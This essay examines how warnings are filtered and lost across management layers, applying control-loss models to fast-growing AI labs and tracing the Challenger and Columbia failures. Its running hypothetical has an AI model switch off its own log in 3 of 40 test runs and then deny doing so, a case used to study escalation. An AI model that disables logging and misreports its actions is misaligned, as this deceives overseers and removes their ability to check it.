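At least one important warning did reach the top of Nokia. About a year before the iPhone went on sale, a market review pointed out that Nokia had no touch-screen phones and was not developing any. The chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates, told them to act on it, and raised it at every executive meeting. Unlike the warnings about Symbian, this one was about a competitor, so it did not accuse anyone in the room of failing, and it matched the chief executive's existing belief that touch screens were the next big thing.

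In 1993 Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford introduced the term "issue selling" for how middle managers win top managers' attention for an issue. A manager decides how to package the issue, whether to raise it alone or with allies, and whether to do so in public or in private. Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues later collected managers' accounts of such attempts at a not-for-profit hospital. The managers emphasised packaging, involving the right people and timing. They said that to do these things well, they needed to know who would be affected, how the hospital usually handled such issues and what its leaders were trying to achieve. These accounts give the managers' own explanations of their success, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of outcomes.

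In the suggestion scheme that Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied, managers were more likely to send an idea upward if its description was longer, but only up to about 220 words. Beyond that, extra length made them less likely to do so. Ten more positive words were associated with a rise of about 13 percentage points in an idea's chance of being sent upward, while negative words made no clear difference. Ideas from the manager's own unit were about 8 percentage points more likely to be sent upward. Better ideas may take more words to explain, so padding a weak one would not necessarily help.

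The head of evaluations could use several of these methods. Three failures in 40 runs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 2% and 20%. If she has the test run 400 times and it fails 30 times, the range narrows to about 5% to 10%, and an intermittent bug becomes easier to find or rule out. Bringing the security team with her would show that people with no stake in her department's work take the result seriously. She could also speak to the vice-president privately before the release meeting, so that he doesn't have to respond for the first time in front of his colleagues.

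Managers can also pass a warning on too late. *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986) cites two studies in which people delayed a message when delivering it too early would have reduced its impact. Delay makes sense for a suggestion about next year's budget, but when only ten days remain to act on a warning, waiting for a better moment could have the same effect as dropping it.

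She can also appeal to the vice-president's own interests. Barndt recounts Herbert Simon's view that people tell a superior something if he would find out anyway, or if not knowing it would embarrass him in front of his own superiors. So she might point out that customers keep logs too and would soon notice the gap. The argument may work, but it shifts the concern from a model that misreports its own behaviour to a company that might look bad. Somebody could then solve the problem by making the gap harder for customers to see. A manager who reframes a concern has to check that the remedy still addresses the original danger.

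Amplifying a warning also uses up goodwill. Vuori and Huy describe a software leader at Nokia who had worked there for more than 15 years, made important innovations and earned millions of euros. He was secure enough to contradict top managers directly, and he did, but they sidelined him. Most middle managers are less secure and will probably fight for only a few concerns a year.

### When filtering is the right thing to do

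Suppose a vice-president is responsible for 500 people who each raise two concerns a month. If every concern reached her and took ten minutes to read, she would spend about 167 hours a month on them, which is a full-time job. Huber describes how organisations cope by sending messages only to those who need them and summarising them on the way. He also cites research showing that when people receive too much, they discard whatever seems least important, and everything else slows down. A team lead who forwards every concern therefore leaves the filtering to someone who is busier and knows less about the work.

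A middle manager who passed every concern up would lose credibility. If he sends up 50 concerns in a year and 2 of them turn out to matter, his boss learns to give each new one a 4% chance of being important, and starts to skim. Many concerns also don't need to go up. If he finds that a broken script switched off a log, he can have it fixed the same afternoon.

Huber distinguishes summarising a message, which shortens it and keeps its meaning, from modifying it, which changes the meaning. This distinction helps to separate useful selection from harmful filtering. Lack of time can justify cutting the evaluator's four-page memo to one sentence, such as "In 3 of 40 runs the model switched off its log and said it hadn't". It can't justify writing "One item open" instead, because the longer sentence takes the vice-president only a few seconds to read and the shorter one leaves out the reason for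 concern.

The manager's reason for dropping a concern also matters. Anthony Downs, who interviewed many administrators for a study published in 1966, concluded that officials exaggerate information favourable to themselves and minimise unfavourable information. The team lead could check his motive by imagining that the same 40 runs had produced equally uncertain good news. If he would have told his boss about it, doubts about the evidence are not his real reason for holding back the bad news.

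Even an honest and competent manager sees only some of the evidence. Another team may have caught the same model misreporting its work in an unrelated test, and that team's manager may also have decided that one odd result was not worth the vice-president's time. Each decision could be reasonable, but only someone who received both results would see that they might be connected. A manager should therefore need much stronger grounds to drop a possible danger than to drop a complaint about the office software, especially since even a small chance of serious harm can justify a precaution.

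A team lead who tells the evaluator what he decided also has a chance to find his own mistake. If he says he blamed the script and closed the matter, she can reply that she already replaced the script and got the same result.

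## How much is lost with each layer of management, and what does fast growth add?

The evaluator's warning changes hands four times on its way to the chief executive. If a little is lost at each step, the chief executive may learn much less than the evaluator reported, even though no manager did anything unusual. Economists have modelled such losses since the 1960s, mainly to explain why companies don't grow without limit.

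### Williamson's model of control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the top managers of a growing company lose control of it because information and instructions pass through more and more people. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person in a chain retold the previous person's version of a passage. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts these experiments. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed, but participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In a similar chain of 18 drawings, an owl became a cat. The evaluator's "3 of 40" is the kind of detail that Bartlett's participants lost early.

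Williamson expected losses even where every manager wants exactly what the boss wants, so his model doesn't depend on the fear that made Nokia's managers hide delays. His second cause of loss is that a fully occupied chief executive can learn about a new division only by knowing less about the old ones.

In the model, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. The span of control, *s*, is the number of people who report directly to one manager. If every manager has 8 subordinates, three steps connect 512 people to the top, because 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. In general, *N* people need about *k* steps, and the fraction *A* survives all of them:

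*k* = log *N* / log *s*

*A* = *a*^*k*

With a span of 8, the results are:

| Fraction carried at each step (*a*) | 512 people, 3 steps | 4,096 people, 4 steps | 32,768 people, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 24% | 17% |

A company that grows from 512 people to 4,096 and keeps *a* at 0.9 loses 7 percentage points. If hurried hiring also lowers *a* to 0.7, the loss is 49 points. In this model, the quality of each step matters more than one added layer. Lowering *a* from 0.9 to 0.87 at each of three steps loses about as much as adding a fourth step at 0.9.

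The same number applies to a company that tries to remove a layer. If each manager has 16 subordinates instead of 8, 4,096 people need three steps instead of four. But each manager has half as much time for each subordinate, and the change helps only if *a* stays above 0.87.

Williamson was interested in output. Another layer multiplies the workforce by *s* but useful work by only *a* × *s*, which is 7.2 when *s* is 8 and *a* is 0.9. The total wage bill rises with the workforce, so once the hierarchy is tall enough, another layer costs more than it earns.

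One bad step can cause more loss than several good ones combined. If three steps each pass on 90% of what they receive and a fourth passes on 50%, only 36% gets through. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses a later version of the model to simulate companies with 3 to 11 levels, and concludes that uniformly high quality is essential wherever one person's work depends on another's.

### Applying the model to warnings

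It makes more sense to treat *a* as the chance that a warning gets through one step with its meaning intact than as the share of its content that gets through, because the effect of losing a third of the evaluator's memo depends heavily on which third is lost. If *a* is 0.9, about two in three warnings would reach the chief executive intact, and the rest would stop or lose their point on the way.

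The closest measured rates come from the role-playing experiments of the 1970s, in which people passed 63% to 77% of the important items upward in a single step. If four successive steps had the same rates, 16% to 35% of the items would get through all four. Those figures are probably too low for serious dangers, since a manager has more reason to pass on a threat to customers than an item in an exercise.

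Multiplying the pass rates at each layer also assumes that managers decide independently. Within one company they probably don't, because they share ideas about what counts as serious. Suppose every manager would pass on the same 90% of warnings. The first manager would drop 10% and the others would drop nothing more, so 90% would reach the top however many layers there were. But the missing 10% might consist entirely of unfamiliar dangers, such as a model that misreports its own behaviour, which none of these managers would pass on.

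The value of *a* may also change when a company adds layers. Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that managers in business units with steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas upward, which suggests that extra layers may lower the quality of each step as well as adding more steps.

Companies with many layers of management do function, which limits how large the losses can be. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck's 2002 summary of his doctoral research, reported that no American business had more than ten levels. Ten levels means nine steps from bottom to top. If 90% of the information survived each step, 39% would reach the top, and if 70% survived, only 4% would. A company whose leaders knew 4% of what they needed to know would not last long, unless managers lower down made most of the decisions.

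*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models companies in which each manager sometimes knows what to do and can otherwise hand the decision to a subordinate. People lower down are better informed but care only about their own part of the organisation. If nobody values power for its own sake, another layer always improves the outcome, because it adds a manager with a wider view who decides only when she is informed and otherwise delegates. Extra layers do harm when managers hold on to decisions they know too little about.

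Dessein and Holden find that this hoarding tends to be worst at the top. They give the example of a university president who could leave an appointment to a dean. The president hesitates because the dean may also know too little and pass the choice to a division head, whose interests are narrower still. They also cite experiments that support the assumed taste for power, in which people valued keeping a decision in their own hands at an average of 17% of the money at stake.

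For a warning, the number of layers in the company therefore matters less than the number of steps to someone who can act on it. If the head of evaluations had the authority to delay a release, the evaluator's finding would need two steps instead of four. The share that gets through would rise from 66% to 81% when *a* is 0.9, and from 24% to 49% when it is 0.7. The drawback is that a head of evaluations may give too little weight to how a delay would hurt everyone else.

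### Can a manager repair what the last one lost?

Williamson assumed that losses only accumulate. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption, arguing that if 90% of a message survives the first step and 95% of that survives the second, 85.5% is left, and it would be odd for a later step to correct the part that was garbled. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disagreed, concluding in 1980 that a company could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency.

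According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Marris and Mueller treated a message as a number, where the version received is *b* times the version sent, plus a random error. Marris and Mueller said that *b* could be less than one with effective monitoring, so each step would shrink the errors it inherited and errors would stop accumulating. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this conclusion, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original, however closely anyone monitors the copying.

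They are right about pure copying. When *b* is below one, the message shrinks along with the errors, which is the same as softening it. At 0.8, a danger the evaluator rates 10 out of 10 becomes about a 4 after four steps.

Managers can also check a summary against its source. A vice-president who reads "one item open" can phone the evaluator or look at the log, and may learn what the summary left out. If managers recover half of the lost warnings this way, a step that passes on 70% of warnings in effect passes on 85%, and 52% survive four steps instead of 24%. Marris and Mueller's optimism is therefore reasonable only where managers check with the source instead of relying on what the manager below has written.

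The two sides also disagree about whether errors add up or compound. This makes little difference over a few steps. Four losses of 10% total 40% if they add up and 34% if they compound.

Checking may work best when nobody can predict it. In Calvo and Wellisz's 1978 model, the height of a hierarchy doesn't limit a company's size if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but it may if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say a later paper refuted this mathematically. The model is also about how hard people work, so it applies to warnings only by analogy. Still, a vice-president who checks a few summaries against the original test results without notice gives every manager below her a reason to summarise accurately.

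Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a boss's questions are only as good as what she already knows, so poor answers lead to worse questions. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of the ten runs, which each lasted 100 decision periods, and the other two collapsed when run for longer.

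However, an earlier version of the simulation, in which the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, produced no collapse. The two researchers thought this relationship unrealistic and substituted a steeper one, citing evidence that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. The collapse depends heavily on that choice, and they say the simulation proves nothing. The vicious circle is still plausible on a smaller scale, since a chief executive who has heard only of "one item open" will ask when it will close rather than what the model did to its log.

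### More warnings for the same people at the top

Growth also increases the number of warnings, but not the time the chief executive has to read them. If each employee raises one concern a year and there are 250 working days, 500 staff raise 2 concerns a day and 5,000 raise 20. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 20 minutes a day in the smaller company and 3 hours and 20 minutes in the larger one. The rate of one a year is arbitrary, but the load rises in proportion to headcount whatever the rate is.

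To keep the chief executive's load at two concerns a day, the managers below her in the larger company must together hold back 90% of concerns. Three managers stand between the evaluator and the chief executive, so each would pass on about 46% of what he receives. A low *a* is therefore necessary for routine concerns but would be disastrous for serious ones.

Suppose 1 concern in 100 is serious, or 50 a year among 5,000 staff. Even if each of the three managers passes on 90% of the serious ones, about 14 a year never reach the chief executive. With 500 staff, there would be only 5 serious concerns a year, and she could read every concern herself.

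AI agents may add to this load. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 AI agents were working six interactive hours for every hour an employee worked, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week, so employees have begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee at the company also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

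How this affects warnings is still conjecture. If an hour of agent work produced as many concerns as an hour of human work, 20 concerns a day would become 140. But agents could also help sort the concerns, or find the evaluator's original result when a summary looks vague.

### How fast AI labs have grown

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). By the end of September 2026 it had 5,300, according to its share-offering prospectus, as described in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its headcount rose 5.6-fold in 21 months, doubling roughly every eight and a half months.

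Earlier growth was also fast, though from a much smaller base. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that within one year Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, OpenAI from 375 to 770, and the smaller developer Cohere from 150 to 275.

Assuming that every manager has 8 subordinates, Williamson's model gives these figures for the two larger labs:

| Lab and date | Employees | Average steps to the top | Survives if *a* = 0.9 | Survives if *a* = 0.7 |
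|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, start of the earlier year | 85 | 2.1 | 80% | 47% |
| Anthropic, later that year | 300 | 2.7 | 75% | 38% |
| OpenAI, February of the same year | 375 | 2.9 | 74% | 36% |
| OpenAI, later that year | 770 | 3.2 | 71% | 32% |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 940 | 3.3 | 71% | 31% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | 4.1 | 65% | 23% |

The headcounts are real, but the span and both values of *a* are assumptions. Layers increase slowly because each new one lets the organisation hold eight times as many people. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic would have added less than one layer on average, reducing the share of warnings that reach the top by about 6 percentage points if *a* stayed at 0.9. If growth has seriously damaged the flow of warnings, it has probably done so by making them less likely to pass each layer.

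When a company's headcount doubles every eight and a half months and few people leave, about half of its staff have been there for less than eight and a half months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). His estimate may not be independent confirmation, since anyone can derive a similar figure from the headcounts.

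Most of the managers must be new to their posts as well. With 8 subordinates per manager, Anthropic would have needed about 117 managers at the end of 2024 and 662 in September 2026. Even if all 117 had stayed, 82% of the 662 would have started managing there within those 21 months. The percentage would be the same for any other number of subordinates per manager, as long as that number stayed constant. Some of the new managers will have managed people elsewhere for years, but they would still have to learn whose test results to trust and whom to call about an odd one.

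It is a conjecture that newness lowers *a* at an AI lab, though related findings support it. Fast growth plausibly makes roles less clear and leaves less time for trust to develop, and the survey of utility employees linked unclear roles and low trust to distorted upward messages. Hiring practices could have the opposite effect, because a new manager with good judgment may handle a warning better than a long-serving one without it. Wilmers and colleagues report that the share of junior posts in Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen, and that hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy.

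*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* recommends dual hierarchies, in which a second reporting line runs beside the first, for small organisations and those with high turnover. For large organisations with low turnover, it recommends mentoring. Neither fits neatly in an AI lab with thousands of staff, most of whom arrived recently, because the lab is large but has few of the long working relationships that mentoring depends on.

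Growth also reduces the share of employees who have informal ties to the founders. In a small lab, an evaluator who knows a founder can mention a worrying result over lunch and bypass every layer of management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names two co-founders as chief executive and president and refers to five others. The company had about 12 employees per founder when it employed 85 people, and has about 757 per founder now that it employs 5,300.

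Suppose each founder can know 100 employees well, with no overlap. Together they would know everyone in a company of 300, 74% of a company of 940, and 13% of a company of 5,300. Suppose also that anyone who knows a founder always tells them about a serious danger, and that other warnings must pass through the managers, with *a* at 0.9. The chance that a warning reaches the top would fall from 93% at 940 employees to 69% at 5,300. Most of this fall would occur because the founders know a smaller share of employees. Even without the extra layers, the chance would drop to 75%.

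These assumptions are generous, since people also keep bad news from bosses they know well. An evaluator at the larger company can still write to the founder, but the founder then has to judge an alarming message from a stranger, with perhaps 19 other messages waiting that day.

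## Where did the warnings stop at NASA?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been writing memos about that joint for more than eight years, and the night before the launch, the company that made the boosters at first recommended against flying.

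Investigators collected the memos and questioned the people involved, so readers can follow the warnings from one layer to the next. NASA numbered its layers, with Level I at the top. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986) describes how each one had to declare a shuttle ready to fly:

| Level | Who | Part in the launch decision |
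|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol, the contractor in Utah that made the boosters | Certified in writing that its hardware was ready |
| III | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and his boss Stanley Reinartz | Reviewed and endorsed Thiokol's certificate |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager at Johnson Space Center in Texas | Collected endorsements for every part of the shuttle |
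| I | Jesse Moore, associate administrator at headquarters in Washington | Chaired the final review |

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, was also Reinartz's superior, but he was outside this chain.

### Eight years of memos

Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze each joint shut. In a 1977 test the joint opened instead, which loosened the rings. Thiokol's engineers didn't think this would cause serious trouble, but some of Marshall's did.

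According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Marshall engineer Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the booster joint design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two stronger memos, which his boss signed and sent up in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Investigators found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

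These warnings stopped at Marshall, one or two levels above Ray, the engineer who wrote them. *The Challenger Accident* (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a chapter in NASA's history of the centre, explains that Marshall's managers trusted Thiokol, which knew more about solid-fuel rockets than they did. Test firings had also gone well. Ray's boss told investigators that someone in his position doesn't keep pushing until his superiors are in a corner. Another engineer, Ben Powers, said that after repeated refusals he and his colleagues had accepted that the design would not change. None of them had asked NASA to stop using the motors.

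The shuttle first flew in 1981, and on its second flight hot gas burned 0.053 of an inch off an O-ring about a quarter of an inch thick. The designers had not expected gas to reach the rings at all. Marshall notified headquarters but left the damage out of the Level I review before the next flight.

Other bad news did reach the top. In December 1982 Marshall conceded Ray's point that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and Levels II and I approved a waiver to let flights continue. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver for headquarters, later said people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

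The tenth flight, early in 1984, damaged two more of these joints. Thiokol then calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 of an inch of a sealing ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 of an inch missing still sealed. Headquarters accepted this margin, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, though NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of the seals. He left the agency soon afterwards, and the full answer did not come until August 1985.

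In January 1985 a shuttle took off after the coldest weather so far, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Soot blew past the main rings in two joints and heat damaged a backup ring. Dunar and Waring's account shows what happened to this news in four reviews the following month:

| Review, February 1985 | What the reviewers heard |
|---|---|
| Booster project, 8 February | Thiokol's engineers explained in detail that cold made the rings harder and slower to seal, but judged the joint acceptable |
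| Marshall's shuttle office, 12 February | The presentation barely mentioned temperature |
| Marshall's director, 14 February | One sentence covered the damaged joints |
| Headquarters (Level I), 21 February | Mulloy left out temperature and called the damage an acceptable risk, partly because the joint had a backup |

Someone who believed the joint was safe could have defended every version. But the last version no longer included the main new finding, and it again cited the backup ring, which Marshall had officially stopped relying on.

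### The launch constraint that Levels I and II never heard about

In April 1985 the main ring failed to seal at all in a nozzle joint, a related joint at the bottom of the booster. Gas burned away 0.171 inches of the ring, when the predicted maximum was 0.070, and damaged the ring behind it. Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July, which bars further flights until someone fixes the problem or shows that it is safe. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

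NASA required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II, but according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Silent Safety Program*, Marshall told neither Level II nor Level I about them. Level II had also cut back the problem reports it received from the projects in 1983, because NASA now considered the shuttle "operational" and wanted to streamline the paperwork. In 1984 and 1985, none of Marshall's monthly lists of open problems went to Level II management. One copy went to a flight control engineer at Johnson.

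Thiokol's engineers were also writing memos. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president for engineering that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Five of the company's 2,500 engineers worked full-time on its O-ring task force, and in October the task force's manager opened a report with the word "HELP!". According to Dunar and Waring, nobody at Marshall saw these memos. Marshall did receive test results from Thiokol in August 1985. At 100°F an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal when the joint moved. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In its report, Thiokol added that it had no reason to think the main seal would ever fail.

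Ten days later Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the joint. The Commission judged their history of the erosion detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperatures from its conclusions. The briefing also bypassed Aldrich, who complained afterwards that headquarters and Marshall had dealt with each other directly. When a warning skips a layer, it can reach the top while the skipped manager, who may be the one running the launch, knows nothing about it.

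On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed because Thiokol had filed a plan to improve the seals. Marshall's booster managers later said the closure was a mistake.

### The night of 27 January 1986

The last warning began early in the afternoon, when Marshall's manager for the rocket motor asked Thiokol whether the cold forecast was a concern. Thiokol's engineers met and concluded that it was, and at 5:45 pm they were on the phone to NASA. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, took the call as a recommendation to delay and urged Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz, who heard the same call, thought the engineers had only raised some questions.

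A longer teleconference started at 8:45 pm. The engineers argued that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and Boisjoly compared this to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was in the twenties. Mulloy disputed the evidence and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against it. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not.

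Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four vice-presidents made the decision without polling the engineers. At 11 pm they told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

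Lund later testified that Thiokol usually had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready. That night, he said, he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, which they couldn't do. Mulloy denied that Marshall had asked for such proof. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's contract was up for renewal, and a month earlier NASA had announced rules for bringing in a second supplier.

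By the time of the launch, these people knew very different things:

| Who | What they knew about the O-rings and the cold |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | All of their own evidence, and that their managers had overruled them |
| Mulloy and Reinartz (Level III) | That Thiokol had advised against launching and then changed its mind, and that its representative in Florida still objected |
| Lucas, Marshall's director | That some people at Thiokol had been worried, but the experts had settled the matter |
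| Aldrich (Level II) | Nothing, although Mulloy and Reinartz phoned him at about 11:30 pm to discuss ice and the recovery ships |
| Moore (Level I) | Nothing |

A commissioner asked Reinartz whether he was the one who decided not to take the matter to Level II. "That is correct, sir," he replied. Mulloy called it a Level III issue that they had resolved.

Another objection stopped even sooner. Powers told his boss at Marshall, John McCarty, that he agreed with Thiokol that it was too cold to launch. McCarty did not tell Hardy, and later said Powers could have spoken for himself. Powers said he didn't override his chain of command.

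The engineers also had stronger evidence than they used. Dunar and Waring point out that the joints between booster segments had problems on all 4 of the coldest flights and on 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems is about 1 in 300. Nobody had plotted this. The discussion focused on one cold flight and one warm flight, both with damage, which seemed to cancel each other out. Choosing the line between cold and warm flights after the accident can make the pattern look cleaner than it was, but even a rough chart would have given Boisjoly an answer when Marshall asked him for numbers.

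### Did the managers hide the danger, get used to it, or fail to see it?

The presidential commission, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, blamed the middle layers of management. It was troubled by what it saw as a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. The unreported launch constraint and the late phone call to Aldrich both fit this explanation. Marshall's resident manager at the launch site told investigators that Mulloy and Reinartz had not wanted to discuss the matter with an official from Johnson, a rival centre, although Marshall had always reported such things before.

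Concealment is a weaker explanation for the earlier years, because headquarters approved the waiver in 1983, accepted erosion in 1984, and kept flying after the August 1985 briefing. To the extent that managers did withhold warnings, the remedy is to take away their discretion by sending every waived safety limit and every recommendation against launch up the management chain automatically.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a group's gradual acceptance of signs of danger as normal. Each time the O-rings showed new damage, engineers and managers analysed it, found a reason to accept it, and treated that amount of damage as the baseline for the next flight.

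The record supports her account of the years before the launch. Hot gas on a ring was at first a surprise, but was later accepted up to a calculated limit. By late 1985 Mulloy was telling headquarters that the latest damage was within accepted experience. Marshall had also stopped logging erosion as an anomaly, so the reporting system that should have alerted Aldrich never did. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that each successful flight with erosion was used as an argument for flying the next one.

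Normalisation explains the night before the launch less well, because Thiokol's engineers did not regard a launch in freezing weather as normal and said so. Ray had never accepted the joint. But where a whole group has normalised a danger, a better escalation path will only tell managers sooner that the danger is acceptable. An AI lab whose earlier models had switched off their logs in 1 run out of 40, and then in 2, might regard the 3 found by the evaluator as unremarkable. It would need to write down its limits before seeing the results, and to have someone outside the team approve any change to them.

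Dunar and Waring are more sympathetic, arguing that Marshall's managers sincerely believed the joint was safe, told their superiors so, and could not have prevented an accident they didn't foresee. Hardy's refusal to launch over Thiokol's objection supports this, as does the fact that headquarters shared the belief. But much of the evidence is what the managers said after seven people had died, when they had strong reasons to describe themselves as honestly mistaken.

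Even if Reinartz and Mulloy sincerely believed the joint was safe, that also doesn't explain why they didn't tell Aldrich about the original recommendation or the argument. They could have been sure of the joint and still mentioned that the contractor's engineers disagreed. If they were sincere, a rule telling managers to escalate whatever worries them would have failed, because they weren't worried. The rule has to require managers to escalate the disagreement itself, whether or not it worries them.

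Vaughan's explanation and the historians' are compatible, since people who have normalised a danger are sincere when they call it safe. Together they explain the years of erosion better than the Commission does. The Commission's explanation of the final night is stronger, because two managers knew of a serious dispute and, whatever their motives, kept it from the person above them.

It is less certain that telling Aldrich would have saved the crew. The launch director and Lucas both testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known more, but they said so after the accident. Reinartz doubted that telling Aldrich would have mattered, because by then both Thiokol and Marshall recommended launching. If Aldrich had heard only that recommendation, Reinartz was probably right. Aldrich would have needed to hear that the engineers still disagreed.

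### The missing safety staff

An independent safety function is a group of staff who judge risk and do not report to the people responsible for schedule or product. After many hours of testimony, the Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited any of them to the teleconference, and none were on the team that ran the countdown.

NASA had safety staff, but they were few and badly placed. At headquarters, one person spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who was responsible for developing the hardware. Marshall's safety workforce was also shrinking as the number of flights rose, because managers thought routine operations needed less checking.

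The Commission believed that a properly staffed safety office might have prevented the accident. The strongest evidence is a trend that nobody analysed. One of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments, and more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards did. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, said the pattern "jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data. But his own office kept labelling the joint as having a backup for more than three years after Marshall reclassified it. Making the office independent would not have corrected that label, because someone with the time and skill would still have had to check it.

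### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. Military cameras might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report of August 2003, identified three requests for such pictures:

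| Who asked | Whom they asked | Where the request ended |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group studying the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | Hale phoned a Defense Department representative, who started work until NASA called it off |
| Bob White, a manager at a contractor | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin phoned the Defense Department to ask what was possible, and that inquiry stopped too |
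| Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the engineers assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson | Shack told him that the shuttle's managers were not asking for pictures |

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had tried to find out who needed the pictures. She did not ask the engineers assessing the damage, found no formal requirement, and ended the effort to get the pictures. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it. He told investigators he didn't want to jump the chain of command. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned, and all seven astronauts died.

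The engineers were in the same position as Thiokol's. Managers would not ask for pictures without proof of danger, which the engineers could not provide without the pictures. The Board concluded that rank and formal channels counted for more than technical knowledge. Safety staff attended the meetings this time but remained passive.

The Board also criticised a slide that the engineers used to present their analysis. Its title suggested that the test data were reassuring, but its last line showed that the foam was about 640 times larger than anything in those tests. The Board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. The mission's managers got only a short spoken summary, which reported no threat to the flight. Pictures might not have saved the crew, but NASA engineers later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult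 but possible if managers had discovered the damage early enough.

Roberto (2026) recalls in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* that he, Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer studied the accident and concluded that leaders sometimes actively play down ambiguous threats. The foam strike and the damaged O-rings on one warm flight were both ambiguous, and in both cases managers chose to carry on.

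### What NASA changed

The Board wanted people with no responsibility for cost or schedule to control technical requirements and any waivers from them. NASA eventually created three "technical authorities", for engineering, safety and crew health, which have their own funding and report outside the programme they judge. Under such a system, a booster manager could no longer waive his own launch constraint, as one had done six times. In 2003 NASA also opened an Engineering and Safety Center, where specialists run their own tests and analyses. Any employee can ask them to look at a problem.

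The formal dissent procedure deals with the kind of dispute that Reinartz kept to himself. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal review:

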